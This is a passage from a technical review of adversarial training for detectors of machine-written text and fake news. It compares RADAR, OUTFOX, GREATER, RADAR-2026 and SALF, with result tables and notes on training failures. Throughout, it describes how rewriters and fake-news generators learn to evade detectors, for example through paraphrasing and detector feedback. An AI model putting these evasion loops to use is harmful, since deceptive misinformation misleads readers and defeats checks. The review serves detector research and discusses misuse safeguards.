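| RADAR-2023 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 0.900 | 0.627 | 0.953 | 0.789 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.426 | 0.902 | 0.282 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 | 0.536 | 0.779 |

Log rank and entropy are statistics that need no training. Log rank reflects how high each token ranks among the source model's predictions, and entropy reflects how spread out the predicted probabilities are at each step. Both require access to the source model, which someone checking an article from an unknown sender wouldn't have.

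RADAR-2023's detector was the only one to do well on both unaltered and reworded text. Hu and colleagues report that it beat entropy, the best rival on reworded text, by 31.64%, which is the relative gap between 0.857 and 0.651. But entropy did slightly worse than guessing on unaltered text, and since nobody knows in advance whether a text has been reworded, it is not a usable alternative. OpenAI's RoBERTa is a better comparison. RADAR-2023 scored 0.23 higher than RoBERTa on reworded text and 0.04 lower on unaltered text.

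RADAR-2023 did best on news, where its lead was also large. The eight detectors had AUROC scores between 0.904 and 0.996 on reworded news. They did worst on reworded essays by non-native speakers, where the average was 0.763 and the detector for one source model, LLaMA, scored only 0.584. The essay scores are less certain because there were only 90 essays, compared with 500 news articles. AUROC also somewhat overstates how well the detector works, since it caught only 24% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate in the comparison described earlier.

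Oddly, the score for news went up after a rewriter had tried to make the text sound more human. This is probably because only the machine texts were rewritten in this test, and rewording leaves traces of its own. Shill and Nandi instead paraphrased both kinds of text, using a model to produce five versions each of 100 human and 100 machine documents. The detector Fast-DetectGPT separated the two groups of paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.95 for the originals. Shill and Nandi conclude that a paraphrase mostly reflects the paraphraser. When only one class is paraphrased, a detector can do well by recognising the rewording.

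Hu and colleagues ran a smaller test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded human news articles and the correct label for the result was "machine". RADAR-2023's detector remained effective, as did OpenAI's RoBERTa and entropy. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo was instructed to make the articles sound less human, which made the test easier. The label is also open to question, because a reporter who writes an article and has a language model polish the wording would get the same flag as someone who let the model write the whole thing.

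Further rounds of rewording made detection no harder, and the detector's AUROC was about 0.9 against a second outside rewriter. Longer texts were easier for RADAR-2023 to detect when unaltered, but harder once reworded.

In one of its most confident mistakes, the detector gave a machine-written news item only a 0.3% probability of being machine-written. The score was nearly right, because the source model had reproduced the human article almost word for word and added a few words at the end.

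A detector trained with one source model often did worse on text from another. On unaltered text from the model Vicuna, Vicuna's own detector scored 0.906, while detectors trained with three other models scored 0.822, 0.749 and 0.684. Detectors generally did better on other models' text if their source model had been trained to follow instructions. The Vicuna detector beat the detector for the model Dolly 2.0 on Dolly's own text, by 0.794 to 0.769.

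### The cost on unaltered text

RADAR-2023 averages 0.856 on unaltered text, below the 0.904 of log rank, a statistic that takes a few lines of code to compute. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered text. The table above suggests how such a trade-off could arise. Log rank separates unaltered machine text from human text well because machine text consists mostly of words to which the source model assigns high probability. On reworded news, its AUROC is only 0.282, which means that the machine text usually looked more human than the human text. A detector that has to label both unaltered and reworded machine text correctly must therefore rely less on word probability.

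Results from detectors that had no adversarial training support this. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, compared a trained RoBERTa, Binoculars, a classifier based on features of the text, and combinations of the three. The combinations that included Binoculars were the most accurate but also lost the most accuracy when a paraphraser reworded the text. They apparently relied on clues that rewording removes.

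The size of the trade-off is less clear. Hu and colleagues varied λ, the weight on machine text in the detector's loss, from 0.1 to 1.0 for one source model, Vicuna. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the AUROC on unaltered text from 0.906 to 0.937 and the AUROC against the outside rewriter from 0.892 to 0.920. This suggests that the default setting did not get the best performance from the detector, and that part of the apparent trade-off came from poor tuning.

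But tuning did not close the gap. On the same unaltered Vicuna text, the average log probability of the tokens, one of the simplest detectors, has an AUROC of 0.969. Hu and colleagues also compared the values of λ on the test datasets, so the best value's score was probably partly luck. If they trained only once with each value, a difference of 0.03 could be chance, since *Fight Poison with Poison* found that RADAR-2023's accuracy varied widely between random seeds when it was trained on few examples.

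That paper also gives a fairer comparison of accuracy on unaltered text, because it built every trained detector on the same RoBERTa model. With between 32 and 256 training examples, RADAR-2023 averaged 85.4% and plain RoBERTa 88.4%. RADAR-2023's lower score is consistent with Hu and colleagues' explanation, though the gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's own adversarially trained detector, REACT, averaged 93.6% on the same texts, so adversarial training does not have to reduce accuracy on unaltered text.

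### Whether the rewriter improved

Hu and colleagues wanted a robust detector and expected a better rewriter as a by-product. In the first of two tests of the rewriter, GPT-2 generated sentences from 100 web documents, and the original T5-large and four trained rewriters reworded them. GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated each result from 1 to 10 for how human it sounded. The trained rewriters got higher ratings than the original, and those trained with larger, instruction-following source models got higher ratings still.

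The other test used pairs of questions from the website Quora that people had judged to mean the same thing. Its measure, iBLEU, rewards a rewording for overlapping with a human paraphrase and penalises it for copying the original:

iBLEU = 0.8 · BLEU(rewording, human paraphrase) − 0.2 · BLEU(rewording, original)

Suppose a rewording has a BLEU score of 0.30 with the human paraphrase and 0.50 with the original. Its iBLEU is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14. Returning the original unchanged might give a BLEU score of 0.35 with the human paraphrase and 1 with the original, for an iBLEU of 0.08. All the trained rewriters scored higher than T5-large.

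This is weak evidence that the contest produced a good rewriter. A language model rated a small sample of short texts on how human they sounded, which is close to what the training rewarded, and a rewriter that changed the meaning could still get the top rating. The model that gave the ratings, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was also the outside rewriter in the detection tests. The iBLEU result is more convincing, because human paraphrases played no part in the reward and a rewording with a different meaning would usually overlap less with them. But Quora questions are very different from news, and the starting point was low. T5-large is a general model, so almost any practice at rewording might have improved it.

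The detection scores don't show an improvement either. The rewriter was trained throughout to evade the detector, but its texts ended up easier to detect than the originals. The final detector's average AUROC was 0.922 on the trained rewriter's texts and 0.856 on the originals.

The results against outside detectors were mixed. The log-rank detector scored 0.209 on the trained rewriter's texts, lower than on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. But OpenAI's RoBERTa detector scored 0.806 on the rewriter's texts and 0.627 on GPT-3.5-Turbo's, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo was not trained against detectors. Hu and colleagues did not report scores for the untrained T5-large, so it is unclear how much the training loop contributed to either result.

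### OUTFOX: learning from examples in the prompt

RADAR-2023 needs many updates to the weights of two models. *OUTFOX* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) avoids these updates by using in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The attacker and the detector are both language models, and each receives the other's output as examples.

The detector first labels a set of essays as human-written or machine-written. The attacker reads essays with these labels and writes new ones meant to be labelled human-written. The detector then receives some of the attacker's essays, correctly labelled as machine-written, as examples for judging further essays. Neither model's weights change, so each model loses anything it has learned when the examples are removed from its prompt.

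The texts were student essays, not news. Adding the attacker's essays to the detector's examples raised its F1 score on the attacker's output from 39.4 to 80.7 out of 100. Its performance on unaltered machine essays hardly changed, so the loss that Hu and colleagues found did not appear here. This may be because examples in a prompt add information without overwriting what the model learned in training.

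Koike and colleagues also gave the detector examples from an outside rewriter that had not adapted to it. With these examples, its F1 score on the attacker's essays was 34.0, lower than with no altered examples. So the detector needed examples from this attacker to improve, rather than just any disguised machine text.

Li and colleagues describe OUTFOX as a method that improves the detector iteratively, but their experiments ran a single exchange, and the attacker never adapted to the improved detector. The gain from 39.4 to 80.7 therefore reflects the detector's advantage from adapting last. It remains open whether a second round would have raised the attacker's success again.

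### GREATER: a stronger attacker in training

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li and colleagues present GREATER, a system that trains a detector against an attacker that makes small changes to machine text instead of rewording all of it. In each training step, the attacker learns from the detector's outputs and produces altered texts. The detector then learns to label both the original and altered versions correctly, with equal weight on each in its loss. The texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers, so GREATER was not tested on news either.

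Li and colleagues ran 17 tests, which they count as 16 attacks because two are variants of the same one. Eleven alter the text without consulting the detector, and six query it repeatedly. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the detector:

| Detector | 11 attacks without queries | 6 attacks with queries | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.75% | 66.20% | 45.20% |
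| RADAR-2023 | 17.07% | 21.26% | 18.55% |
| CERT-ED (static training with random deletions) | 14.66% | 17.52% | 15.67% |
| OUTFOX | 6.20% | not tested | – |
| GREATER | 1.78% | 12.42% | 5.53% |

GREATER's advantage over earlier defences is larger than the 0.67 percentage points that Li and colleagues report in their abstract. That figure is the difference between GREATER's 5.53% and OUTFOX's 6.20%. But OUTFOX's detector is a closed commercial model, and they did not run the six querying attacks on it, so its average leaves out the harder attacks. On the 11 attacks that both were tested on, GREATER leads by 4.4 points. It leads CERT-ED, the best rival tested on every attack, by 10.1 points.

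Another difference is that OUTFOX is a large language model, while the other detectors in the table share a base model of 279 million parameters. Some of its success probably comes from this difference rather than its training method.

Training against a stronger attacker made the detector more robust. Li and colleagues measured the attacker's strength by the number of queries it could make for each text. The success rate of an outside paraphrasing attack on the finished detector fell from 10.80% at the weakest setting to 3.45% at the strongest. The other attacks they tried also became less successful. More queries take more computing time, so a developer has to weigh the added robustness against the added time.

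The benefit also depended on the detector's base model. After GREATER's training, the paraphrasing attack succeeded 1.7% of the time against the largest of seven other base models and 43.4% of the time, down from 97.1%, against one of the smallest.

GREATER's own attacker remained a serious problem for the trained detector, succeeding 46.08% of the time, compared with 96.58% against the undefended one. The other five querying attacks averaged under 6%, so the overall mean of 5.53% greatly understates this attacker's success. Each success did take more queries after training, with the average rising from 63 to 191. The attacker in this test could query the finished detector, as it could if the detector were in public use.

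Two other results suggest that GREATER did not lower its attack success rates simply by labeling more text of every kind as machine-written. On German and Urdu texts, its accuracy averaged 69.6%, compared with 62.2% for the undefended detector. When *Fight Poison with Poison* retrained it on a few examples, its accuracy on unaltered text was 87.2%, about a point below plain RoBERTa. Neither result includes a false positive rate for the English texts in the main experiment.

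### Separating the loop from the extra data

All three detectors were trained on altered text that was missing from the training data of most detectors they were compared with. Without a control detector trained on a fixed set of that text, their gains could come from the extra data alone.

RADAR-2023 has no control with a fixed rewriter, like the one Ma and colleagues ran for RADAR-2026. Such a control would train the detector on reworded text and on text from the eight source models. RADAR-2023's closest competitor, OpenAI's RoBERTa, lacked both kinds of examples because it had trained on text from GPT-2.

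The GREATER experiments provide the closest available comparison for RADAR-2023. Li and colleagues trained one detector on a fixed set of paraphrased machine texts, and the paraphrasing attack succeeded against it 6.27% of the time. The attack succeeded 2.08% of the time against their version of RADAR-2023, which used the same base model. This favours the loop, but the attack succeeded 70.58% of the time against the undefended detector, so most of the improvement came from having any paraphrased examples in training. The two detectors may also have trained on text from different rewriters, which could explain some of the remaining 4-point difference.

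OUTFOX comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation, because its detector used the same model in each condition and only the examples changed. However, the attacker that supplied the helpful examples was also the attacker in the test, so the result shows only that a detector can learn to recognise a current opponent. This is the least demanding meaning of "stronger" set out at the beginning.

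GREATER has a real control. Li and colleagues switched off the attacker's updates, trained the detector on static texts instead, and tested both versions with the outside paraphrasing attack after every epoch, or pass through the training data. They also tested the attacker from the full loop against a fixed, undefended detector:

| Epoch | Paraphrasing attack on detector, static training | Paraphrasing attack on detector, co-training | GREATER's attacker on fixed detector |
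|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.04% | 57.64% | 77.04% |
| 2 | 52.17% | 46.08% | 79.03% |
| 3 | 45.52% | 21.85% | 84.61% |
| 4 | 40.17% | 10.28% | 88.94% |
| 5 | 34.52% | 4.77% | 94.06% |
| 6 | 34.08% | 3.45% | 96.58% |

The two detectors were almost equal after one epoch. The static detector then improved slowly and levelled off at 34%, while the co-trained one kept improving as its attacker did. This fits the curriculum argument for co-training. Both sides also improved against opponents that stayed fixed. But the attacker got better only at evasion. Its changes shifted the texts' perplexity by 35 points on average, so they probably made the writing less natural.

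A gap of 30 points is too large to dismiss, but adaptation may not explain all of it. The co-trained detector trained on newly altered texts in every epoch. If the static detector trained on the same altered texts six times, it had less variety to learn from, and a fixed attacker that kept producing new texts might have closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues don't describe the static texts in enough detail to rule this out, and the comparison covers only one attack.

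Static training also did much better when its examples matched the test. Paraphrasing succeeded 6.27% of the time against the detector trained on a fixed set of paraphrases, close to the 3.45% for the full loop. That detector was weaker against other attacks, and the 11 attacks without queries succeeded 24.41% of the time on average. Similarly, RADAR-2023 was the best of all the detectors against paraphrasing, the attack its rewriter is trained to carry out, but one attack of a different kind succeeded against it 41.5% of the time. On average it did worse than CERT-ED, which was never trained against an opponent that learned. The range of attacks a detector can resist seems to depend at least as much on the range of changes its training partner can make as on whether the two models take turns.

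## Training a fake-news writer against a detector of falsehood

Even a detector that recognises all machine writing can't tell whether an article is true, so several groups have instead trained fake-news writers and falsehood detectors against each other. In RADAR-2026, the best-controlled of these studies, co-training produced a better detector than static training did, but giving the detector other news reports to compare with the article helped more.

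### Why these detectors look up evidence

A detector trained on labelled articles learns whatever features separate true articles from false ones in that collection, even features unrelated to truth. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested four such cues: sentiment, style, topic and perplexity. They arranged the training data so that a cue matched the label, for example with false stories mostly negative and true ones mostly positive, then reversed the match in the test data. On GossipCop, a collection of true and false celebrity news, a detector built on the language model DeBERTa scored 79% after ordinary training but 26% when perplexity was the misleading cue. On some other collections, the reversal made no difference.

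Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* that large language models that judge news without special training can become less accurate but stay confident when only an article's tone changes.

Schuster and colleagues had already recommended in 2019 that research on machine-written misinformation move away from style. They cited psychological studies in which liars stay close to the truth, and expected fake news to work the same way, with a few false statements in an otherwise accurate article. Catching such an article requires comparing its claims with other sources.

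*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) found problems with using claims from two fact-checking websites to test detectors of this kind. The paper tested several language models, at first without search, on 9,244 claims from PolitiFact and 3,212 from Snopes, covering about nine years. On Snopes, GPT-4o was almost perfect on old claims, probably because its training data included the fact-checks, and did worse on recent ones. A Google search restored its performance, but a search can find the published verdict.

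On PolitiFact, the models performed better on claims from later years, even those newer than their training data. The much smaller RoBERTa, which has far less knowledge of the world, showed the same trend. Recent false claims had evidently become easier to recognise by how they sound, so a good score on PolitiFact is weak evidence that a model can check facts.

### A test set of false stories about real events

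Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark from 431 NBC News stories published in the first two weeks of March 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote a false version of each story and revised it over six rounds. Each time, a GPT-4o detector gave it written reasons for doubting the previous version. The aim was to produce the most plausible version that still contradicted the true story.

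The researchers read every pair and removed 29 in which the rewrite was not false, leaving 402 true and 402 false items. They also fact-checked 100 of these items using Google, without seeing the labels, and were right 99% of the time, so the fakes can be exposed with an ordinary search.

The table gives GPT-4o's AUROC as a detector, in per cent, on the first and last versions of the fakes. Neither source of evidence included NBC News.

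| Evidence available to the detector | First version | Last version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| 811,000 news articles from the same month | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| Google results | 93.1 | 86.1 |

AUROC fell most, by 17.5 points, when the detector used the collection of news articles, which it had also used while the generator was adapting to it. AUROC also fell when the detector used Google, and for the four other language models that Chen and colleagues tested as detectors, so the generator had learned more than how to exploit a quirk of one detector.

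Without evidence, GPT-4o performed close to chance from the start. It had no information about the events, and it gave some true stories low ratings because they were surprising. Retrieval raised its average plausibility rating for true stories from 7.8 to 9.3 out of 10, but it also raised the ratings for false ones. Asking the model to reason step by step first helped slightly when it had Google results and not at all when it had no evidence.

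The true stories average 41 words and the fakes 53, so a detector could get some of its score from length alone.

This procedure trained the generator against a fixed detector, the reverse of static training, which trains a detector against a fixed generator. Ma and colleagues used the finished benchmark to test a detector from a full loop, in which both models are trained.

### One round of RADAR-2026

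The generator in Ma and colleagues' system receives a true news report, along with three related reports as models of realistic writing. It must write a version of the true report that keeps the sober style but gets a fact wrong. Given a report that the council voted to close the bridge for repairs, for example, it might describe the same meeting but write that the council voted to demolish the bridge.

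A retrieval system finds those reports. One neural network turns every article in a news collection into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the article in question. The system then returns the articles whose numbers match best, which finds reports about the same subject even if they use different words. Ma and colleagues used the same collection of 811,000 articles that the benchmark uses, but removed the true originals and close copies so the detector could not look up the article it was judging.

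Next, the detector receives the false article and three reports that the system has retrieved for it. If another newspaper reported on the bridge repairs, the detector can compare the two accounts. It then estimates the probability that the article is real.

When the detector catches a fake, the generator receives a written critique of it in the next round. The detector is a DeBERTa classifier and can't write, so an unmodified copy of the generator's language model writes the critique. This copy is given the true article, the fake, the detector's scores and the words that most influenced the verdict. Because the critique is one model's explanation of another model's decision, it may not name the real cause. For a fake that gets past the detector, the generator receives only the detector's score.

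The detector then learns from equal numbers of fake and true articles. The true articles are a separate sample, not the originals of the fakes.

The generator changes in two ways. Its instructions for the next round include the critique and an example of a fake that succeeded earlier. Its weights also change slightly, through ordinary training on a successful fake with the loss

L = L_CE + λ · KL(current generator, original generator)

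L_CE is the cross-entropy of the tokens in the chosen fake, and the second term is the KL penalty. This method needs no policy gradient because the generator imitates a finished text instead of learning from a reward. The published algorithm takes one such step per round, on one article, so the weights change only five times in five rounds. Most of the generator's adaptation probably comes from changes to its instructions.

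### The gain from the loop and the gain from evidence

Ma and colleagues ran the loop with three small language models as generators. One control was static training, as described in the first section. The other trained the detector once on 2,500 fakes from a fixed generator, the same number that the loop produces over five rounds. The scores are AUROC in per cent on Chen and colleagues' benchmark:

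| Generator | One-time training, with retrieval | Static training, with retrieval | RADAR-2026, with retrieval | RADAR-2026, detector without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.64 | 71.36 | 74.18 | 61.65 |
| Gemma3-4B | 71.29 | 68.30 | 75.13 | 59.67 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.10 | 69.90 | 75.58 | 68.43 |

These figures come from the current version of the paper, which no longer reports the first version's headline figure of 86.98%.

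RADAR-2026 beat static training by 2.8, 6.8 and 5.7 points. The 6.8-point gain was for Gemma, where one-time training did better than static training, and the loop beat one-time training by 3.8 points. Against the better control in each case, the loop added between 2.8 and 5.7 points.

Giving the detector retrieved evidence added 7.2 to 15.5 points. With all three generators, a statically trained detector with evidence did better than a co-trained detector without it, so evidence is a better choice than co-training for anyone who can use only one.

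Search quality also matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, searching Google instead of the news collection raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the final fakes by 21 points. Ma and colleagues found that retrieval made no difference when the retrieved reports had few words in common with the article, but added 9 to 11 points when the overlap was larger. The benefit was about the same for moderate and high overlap, so it didn't come only from near-copies. But the first report of an event can't be checked this way, because no one else has covered the story yet.

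With five retrieved reports instead of three, RADAR-2026's scores dropped by 3 to 6 points, to 68.30, 72.14 and 70.52. These drops are as large as the loop's whole advantage. Ma and colleagues chose three reports based on this comparison, which they seem to have made on the test articles. If so, the choice may have favoured RADAR-2026 over the controls, which might have done better with a different number.

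The benchmark's fakes came from GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, so the main results already test the detectors on an outside generator. For a second test, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Instant write new fakes. RADAR-2026's detectors scored 69.20, 69.35 and 69.59 on these, 3 to 5 points above the better control in each case, an advantage about as large as on the first benchmark.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because nobody has repeated these runs with different random seeds. If the main test used all 804 items, the sampling error of an AUROC near 75% is about 1.7 points by a standard formula, not counting variation between training runs. RADAR-2026 came first with every generator on both sets of fakes, which is some reassurance, but the three generators share the same test items, so they aren't three independent experiments.

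The paper includes no human ratings of the fakes. It also doesn't test the generator against outside detectors, so it can't show whether the training loop improved both the generator and the detector.

### Written reasons as a training signal

A score tells a generator that the detector rejected an article. Written reasons can also identify the claim that gave it away, which should allow a more useful revision. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the feedback that their generator received. After two rounds, the detector with the news collection had these scores (a lower AUROC means more deceptive fakes):

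| Feedback to the generator | Detector's AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Reasons from a detector with evidence | 76.9 |
| Reasons from a detector without evidence | 80.4 |
| Only scores from a detector with evidence | 82.0 |
| Only scores from a detector without evidence | 81.1 |

Reasons based on evidence helped the generator most. By the sixth round, they had lowered the AUROC to 64.9%, while reasons from a detector that looked nothing up had lowered it to 71.4%. Scores alone were hardly more useful to the generator when the detector had evidence, so the generator apparently benefited from what the reasons revealed about that evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that strengthening the detector also helps the generator become stronger.

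In RADAR-2026, the written critiques seem to improve the detector, but no more than showing the generator examples of fakes that succeeded before. Removing the critiques lowered the detector's AUROC by 3.0, 1.6 and 3.0 points for the three generators, while removing the examples lowered it by 3.4, 2.3 and 4.0 points. Ma and colleagues did not train a version of their generator by policy gradient, so their experiments don't show whether written critiques work better than a numerical reward.

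With both kinds of feedback removed, the generator adapted only through its five small weight updates, so the detector should have scored almost the same as with static training. Instead, it scored 4.9 points lower for Qwen, 4.2 points higher for Gemma and 1.3 points higher for Phi. These large and opposite differences are probably due to chance variation between runs rather than the five small updates. If chance variation is this large, the effects of the critiques and the examples could also be partly chance.

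### SALF: both sides revise their instructions

*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025), abbreviated SALF, goes further and updates no weights. Both sides are commercial language models, and only the text of their instructions changes from round to round. A written assessment of the last attempt replaces the loss, written advice replaces the gradient, and revised instructions replace updated weights. This works with models available only through a paid service, but following the advice is not guaranteed to lead to an improvement, whereas following a gradient is if the step is small enough.

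SALF's detector stages a debate. One team of models argues that the article is true and another that it is false, and a further model reads the transcript and gives the verdict. The generator starts from an existing false story and rewords it without changing its claims. Its objective gives equal weight to two quantities:

reward = 0.5 × (share of fakes that escape detection) + 0.5 × (similarity in meaning to the original)

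In the first round on GossipCop, 55% of the fakes escaped detection and the similarity was 0.90, for a reward of 0.72. In the second, 59% escaped and the similarity was 0.88, for a reward of 0.74. The reward rose by 0.015, less than the 0.05 that Tian and colleagues had set as the threshold for continuing, so they regarded the process as nearly finished. But the generator was still getting better at evading an outside detector called ARG, whose F1 score on fakes fell from 0.656 to 0.565 in the first round and to 0.504 in the second.

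The main test used five fixed detectors and two datasets, GossipCop and Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts. After one round of rewording, the detectors' F1 scores on fakes had fallen by an average of 53.4% on the Chinese set and 34.2% on the English one. These are relative falls, and the averages hide large differences:

| Detector | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | English, before | English, after |
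|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.186 | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.119 |
| ENDEF | 0.711 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.565 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 | 0.360 | 0.619 | 0.501 |

The first two are general language models with no special training for the task, and they failed almost completely. The other three were trained to detect fake news, and ENDEF's score hardly fell on the English set. DeepSeek V3 scored lowest on both sets after the rewording, even though it had written the new versions itself, so Grover's advantage on its own text did not appear here.

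Human reviewers judged that 98% of the rewordings kept the original meaning. The claims were as false as before, so the detectors must have relied largely on how the stories were worded. None of the five detectors looked anything up, and Tian and colleagues name retrieval as their next step.

People also had trouble spotting the reworded fakes. Evaluators judged 100 reworded fakes and 100 true stories from each dataset. On the English set, their F1 score on fakes fell from 0.615 for the original fakes to 0.214 for the reworded ones. That lower score and the reported accuracy of 48% imply that they caught about 14 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 100 true stories, which is no better than guessing.

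The size of the English fall is less certain, because the figures for the original fakes are inconsistent. The paper gives an accuracy of 81%, an F1 of 0.615 on fakes and an average F1 of 0.702 over both classes, which implies 0.789 on true stories. These figures can't all come from a single set of answers, because the higher of the two F1 scores would have to be at least as high as the accuracy. The Chinese results are consistent, and they show the F1 on fakes falling from 0.708 to 0.507. If both tests had equal numbers of true and false stories, that corresponds to catching about 67 of 100 fakes before the rewording and 40 after it.

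### What SALF's detector learned

SALF's own detector improved much less. When it misses a fake, the system extracts the strategy from the generator's instructions and adds it to the instructions of the team that argues the article is false. After one such update, the F1 score on the reworded fakes rose from 0.283 to 0.356 on the Chinese set and from 0.619 to 0.696 on the English set.

Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the test appears to contain only fakes. In all four results, accuracy equals recall, the share of fakes that the detector catches, as it would if there were no true articles. The F1 scores also fit this explanation. Without true articles there can be no false alarms, so precision is 1 and F1 equals 2r/(1 + r), where r is the recall. Recall on the English set was 0.449 before the update, for which the formula gives 0.62, the reported F1. The other three scores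 match the formula too.

Like attack success rate, this test doesn't penalise a detector for flagging everything. The update also makes the detector more likely to flag true stories, because it strengthens only the team that argues for "false". Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the detector flagging more stories overall, whether true or false.

False alarms are a concern with celebrity news. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four recent language models true articles from GossipCop. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-alarm rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news changed little, so their style was not the main reason. This kind of difference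 isn't visible in an overall accuracy figure, and it can't be measured without true articles in the test.

The detector also used the generator's instructions, which no real defender gets. Tian and colleagues did not test whether the detector could have identified the strategy from the fakes alone.

An older loop, *LLM-GAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence that revising instructions can help a detector. GPT-3.5-Turbo is both the generator and the detector. When the detector is right, its explanation goes to the generator, and when it is wrong, the generator's explanation goes to the detector. The detector is also prompted to analyse its mistakes on labelled training articles. In tests, it did better on both true and false stories than GPT-3.5-Turbo given a few examples. On GossipCop, its F1 was 0.712 on false stories and 0.934 on true ones, compared with 0.519 and 0.884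 for that baseline.

About half of that gain came from the labelled articles. Without the study of past mistakes, the average F1 over both classes was 0.765, compared with 0.702 for plain GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.823 for the full system. The paper has no static control and no test of the generator. One failure also shows a danger of explanations without evidence. The detector accepted a story with an official's name changed. Its explanation referred to reports confirming the event, although the paper doesn't describe the detector searching for any.

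### Unequal gains and the risk of misuse

SALF's results suggest that the generator benefits more from a loop than the detector does. Part of the difference comes from the design, which gave the generator detailed advice on every attempt but gave the detector only one addition to its instructions and no evidence. RADAR-2026 shows that a detector can improve more reliably with retrieval and actual training, but nobody measured how much the generator improved. A fair comparison would test both sides of one loop against outside opponents, and none of these papers does that.

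The generator's improvement also carries over to new settings more easily than the detector's. SALF's generator deceived five detectors and a group of readers that had played no part in the loop. Its detector improved only against fakes from the generator whose strategy it had been given. A malicious user could run such a loop and keep only the generator.

Written explanations make this problem harder because they also help honest users. A journalist can check a reason but not a bare probability. Yet a public service that explained each verdict would give anyone the feedback that made Chen and colleagues' fakes most deceptive. Withholding the reasons would slow an attacker but not stop one. Even when the generator received only scores from the detector with evidence, that detector's AUROC fell from 86.1% to 82.0% between the first and second rounds.

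The groups drew different conclusions about release. Chen and colleagues published their code and data, citing the argument from the Grover debate that defenders need access to generators. Tian and colleagues give SALF's code only to verified researchers who ask for it, under oversight. This restriction is a modest barrier, because the paper describes the method and anyone can pay for access to the models. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their system to write more deceptive misinformation, so they advise against using the generator to produce content. For anyone who uses it to test a detector, they recommend rate limits, logging and human review. The LLM-GAN paper also recommends checks on what users submit and human review of the explanations.

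A team could also keep its generator private and release only its trained detector and a fixed set of labelled fakes, much as OpenAI at first released only samples from the larger versions of GPT-2. But a fixed set goes out of date. Chen and colleagues' stories are from March 2024, and newer language models may have learned about those events in training, so a detector built on one of these models could do well on the stories without looking anything up.

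## How the training fails and what steadies it

When the generator and detector train against each other, every update to one changes what the other has to learn. Training can therefore fail in ways that training on a fixed set of texts does not, and a developer who watches only the two losses may miss these failures.

### A detector that wins too easily

Early in training, a detector can often reject everything the generator writes, and the generator's loss then goes flat. The detector gives each text a raw score s, which a sigmoid function converts into D, the estimated probability that a person wrote the text. In the minimax game, the generator minimises log(1 − D). The slope of this loss with respect to s is −D, so when D is close to zero, a small improvement in the text hardly changes the loss.

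*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* traces the problem to cross-entropy, which flattens out once a classifier has the right answer. This is harmless for the detector, which has nothing left to learn, but the generator needs the slope most at exactly that point. The usual remedy is the non-saturating loss, −log D. With this loss, the generator tries to make the detector's wrong answer more probable, and the slope is −(1 − D):

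| D for a machine text | Slope of log(1 − D) | Slope of −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.999 |

*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) showed that a generator with this loss can bring together two bell-shaped distributions that start far apart, and that its gradient does not vanish even when the detector is optimal. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) adds that the new loss makes training less stable and more prone to oscillation.

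A text generator trained by policy gradient receives only the scores, not these slopes, so its signal is flat when the rewards are almost identical. If two articles score 0.001 and 0.002, their rewards differ by 0.001 when the reward is D and by 0.69 when it is log D. Standardising the rewards within a group, as GRPO does, also restores the difference, but it risks magnifying noise, as described earlier.

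This failure is visible when the detector's accuracy on new output stays near 100% while the generator's rewards stop improving. Some researchers respond by updating the detector less often. Damani and colleagues update theirs only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the detector's score, and updates the detector only when the average reward over the last three generator updates exceeds 1. If every piece of music had the same score, D would have to exceed 0.63, so the detector learns only once it leans towards accepting the generator's music as real.

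A detector can also start out too weak to give useful scores, so developers often train it first, before training the two models against each other. Chi and colleagues tested this warm-up with a 7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 50.8 when both models had a warm-up. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score to 49.7, because the detector could easily tell the student's early answers from the teacher's. Skipping the detector's warm-up lowered it to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary training. Damani and colleagues train only the detector for the first 20 steps. They also show it only model answers that pass the automatic check, so that it learns how correct model answers differ from human ones rather than to reject obvious errors.

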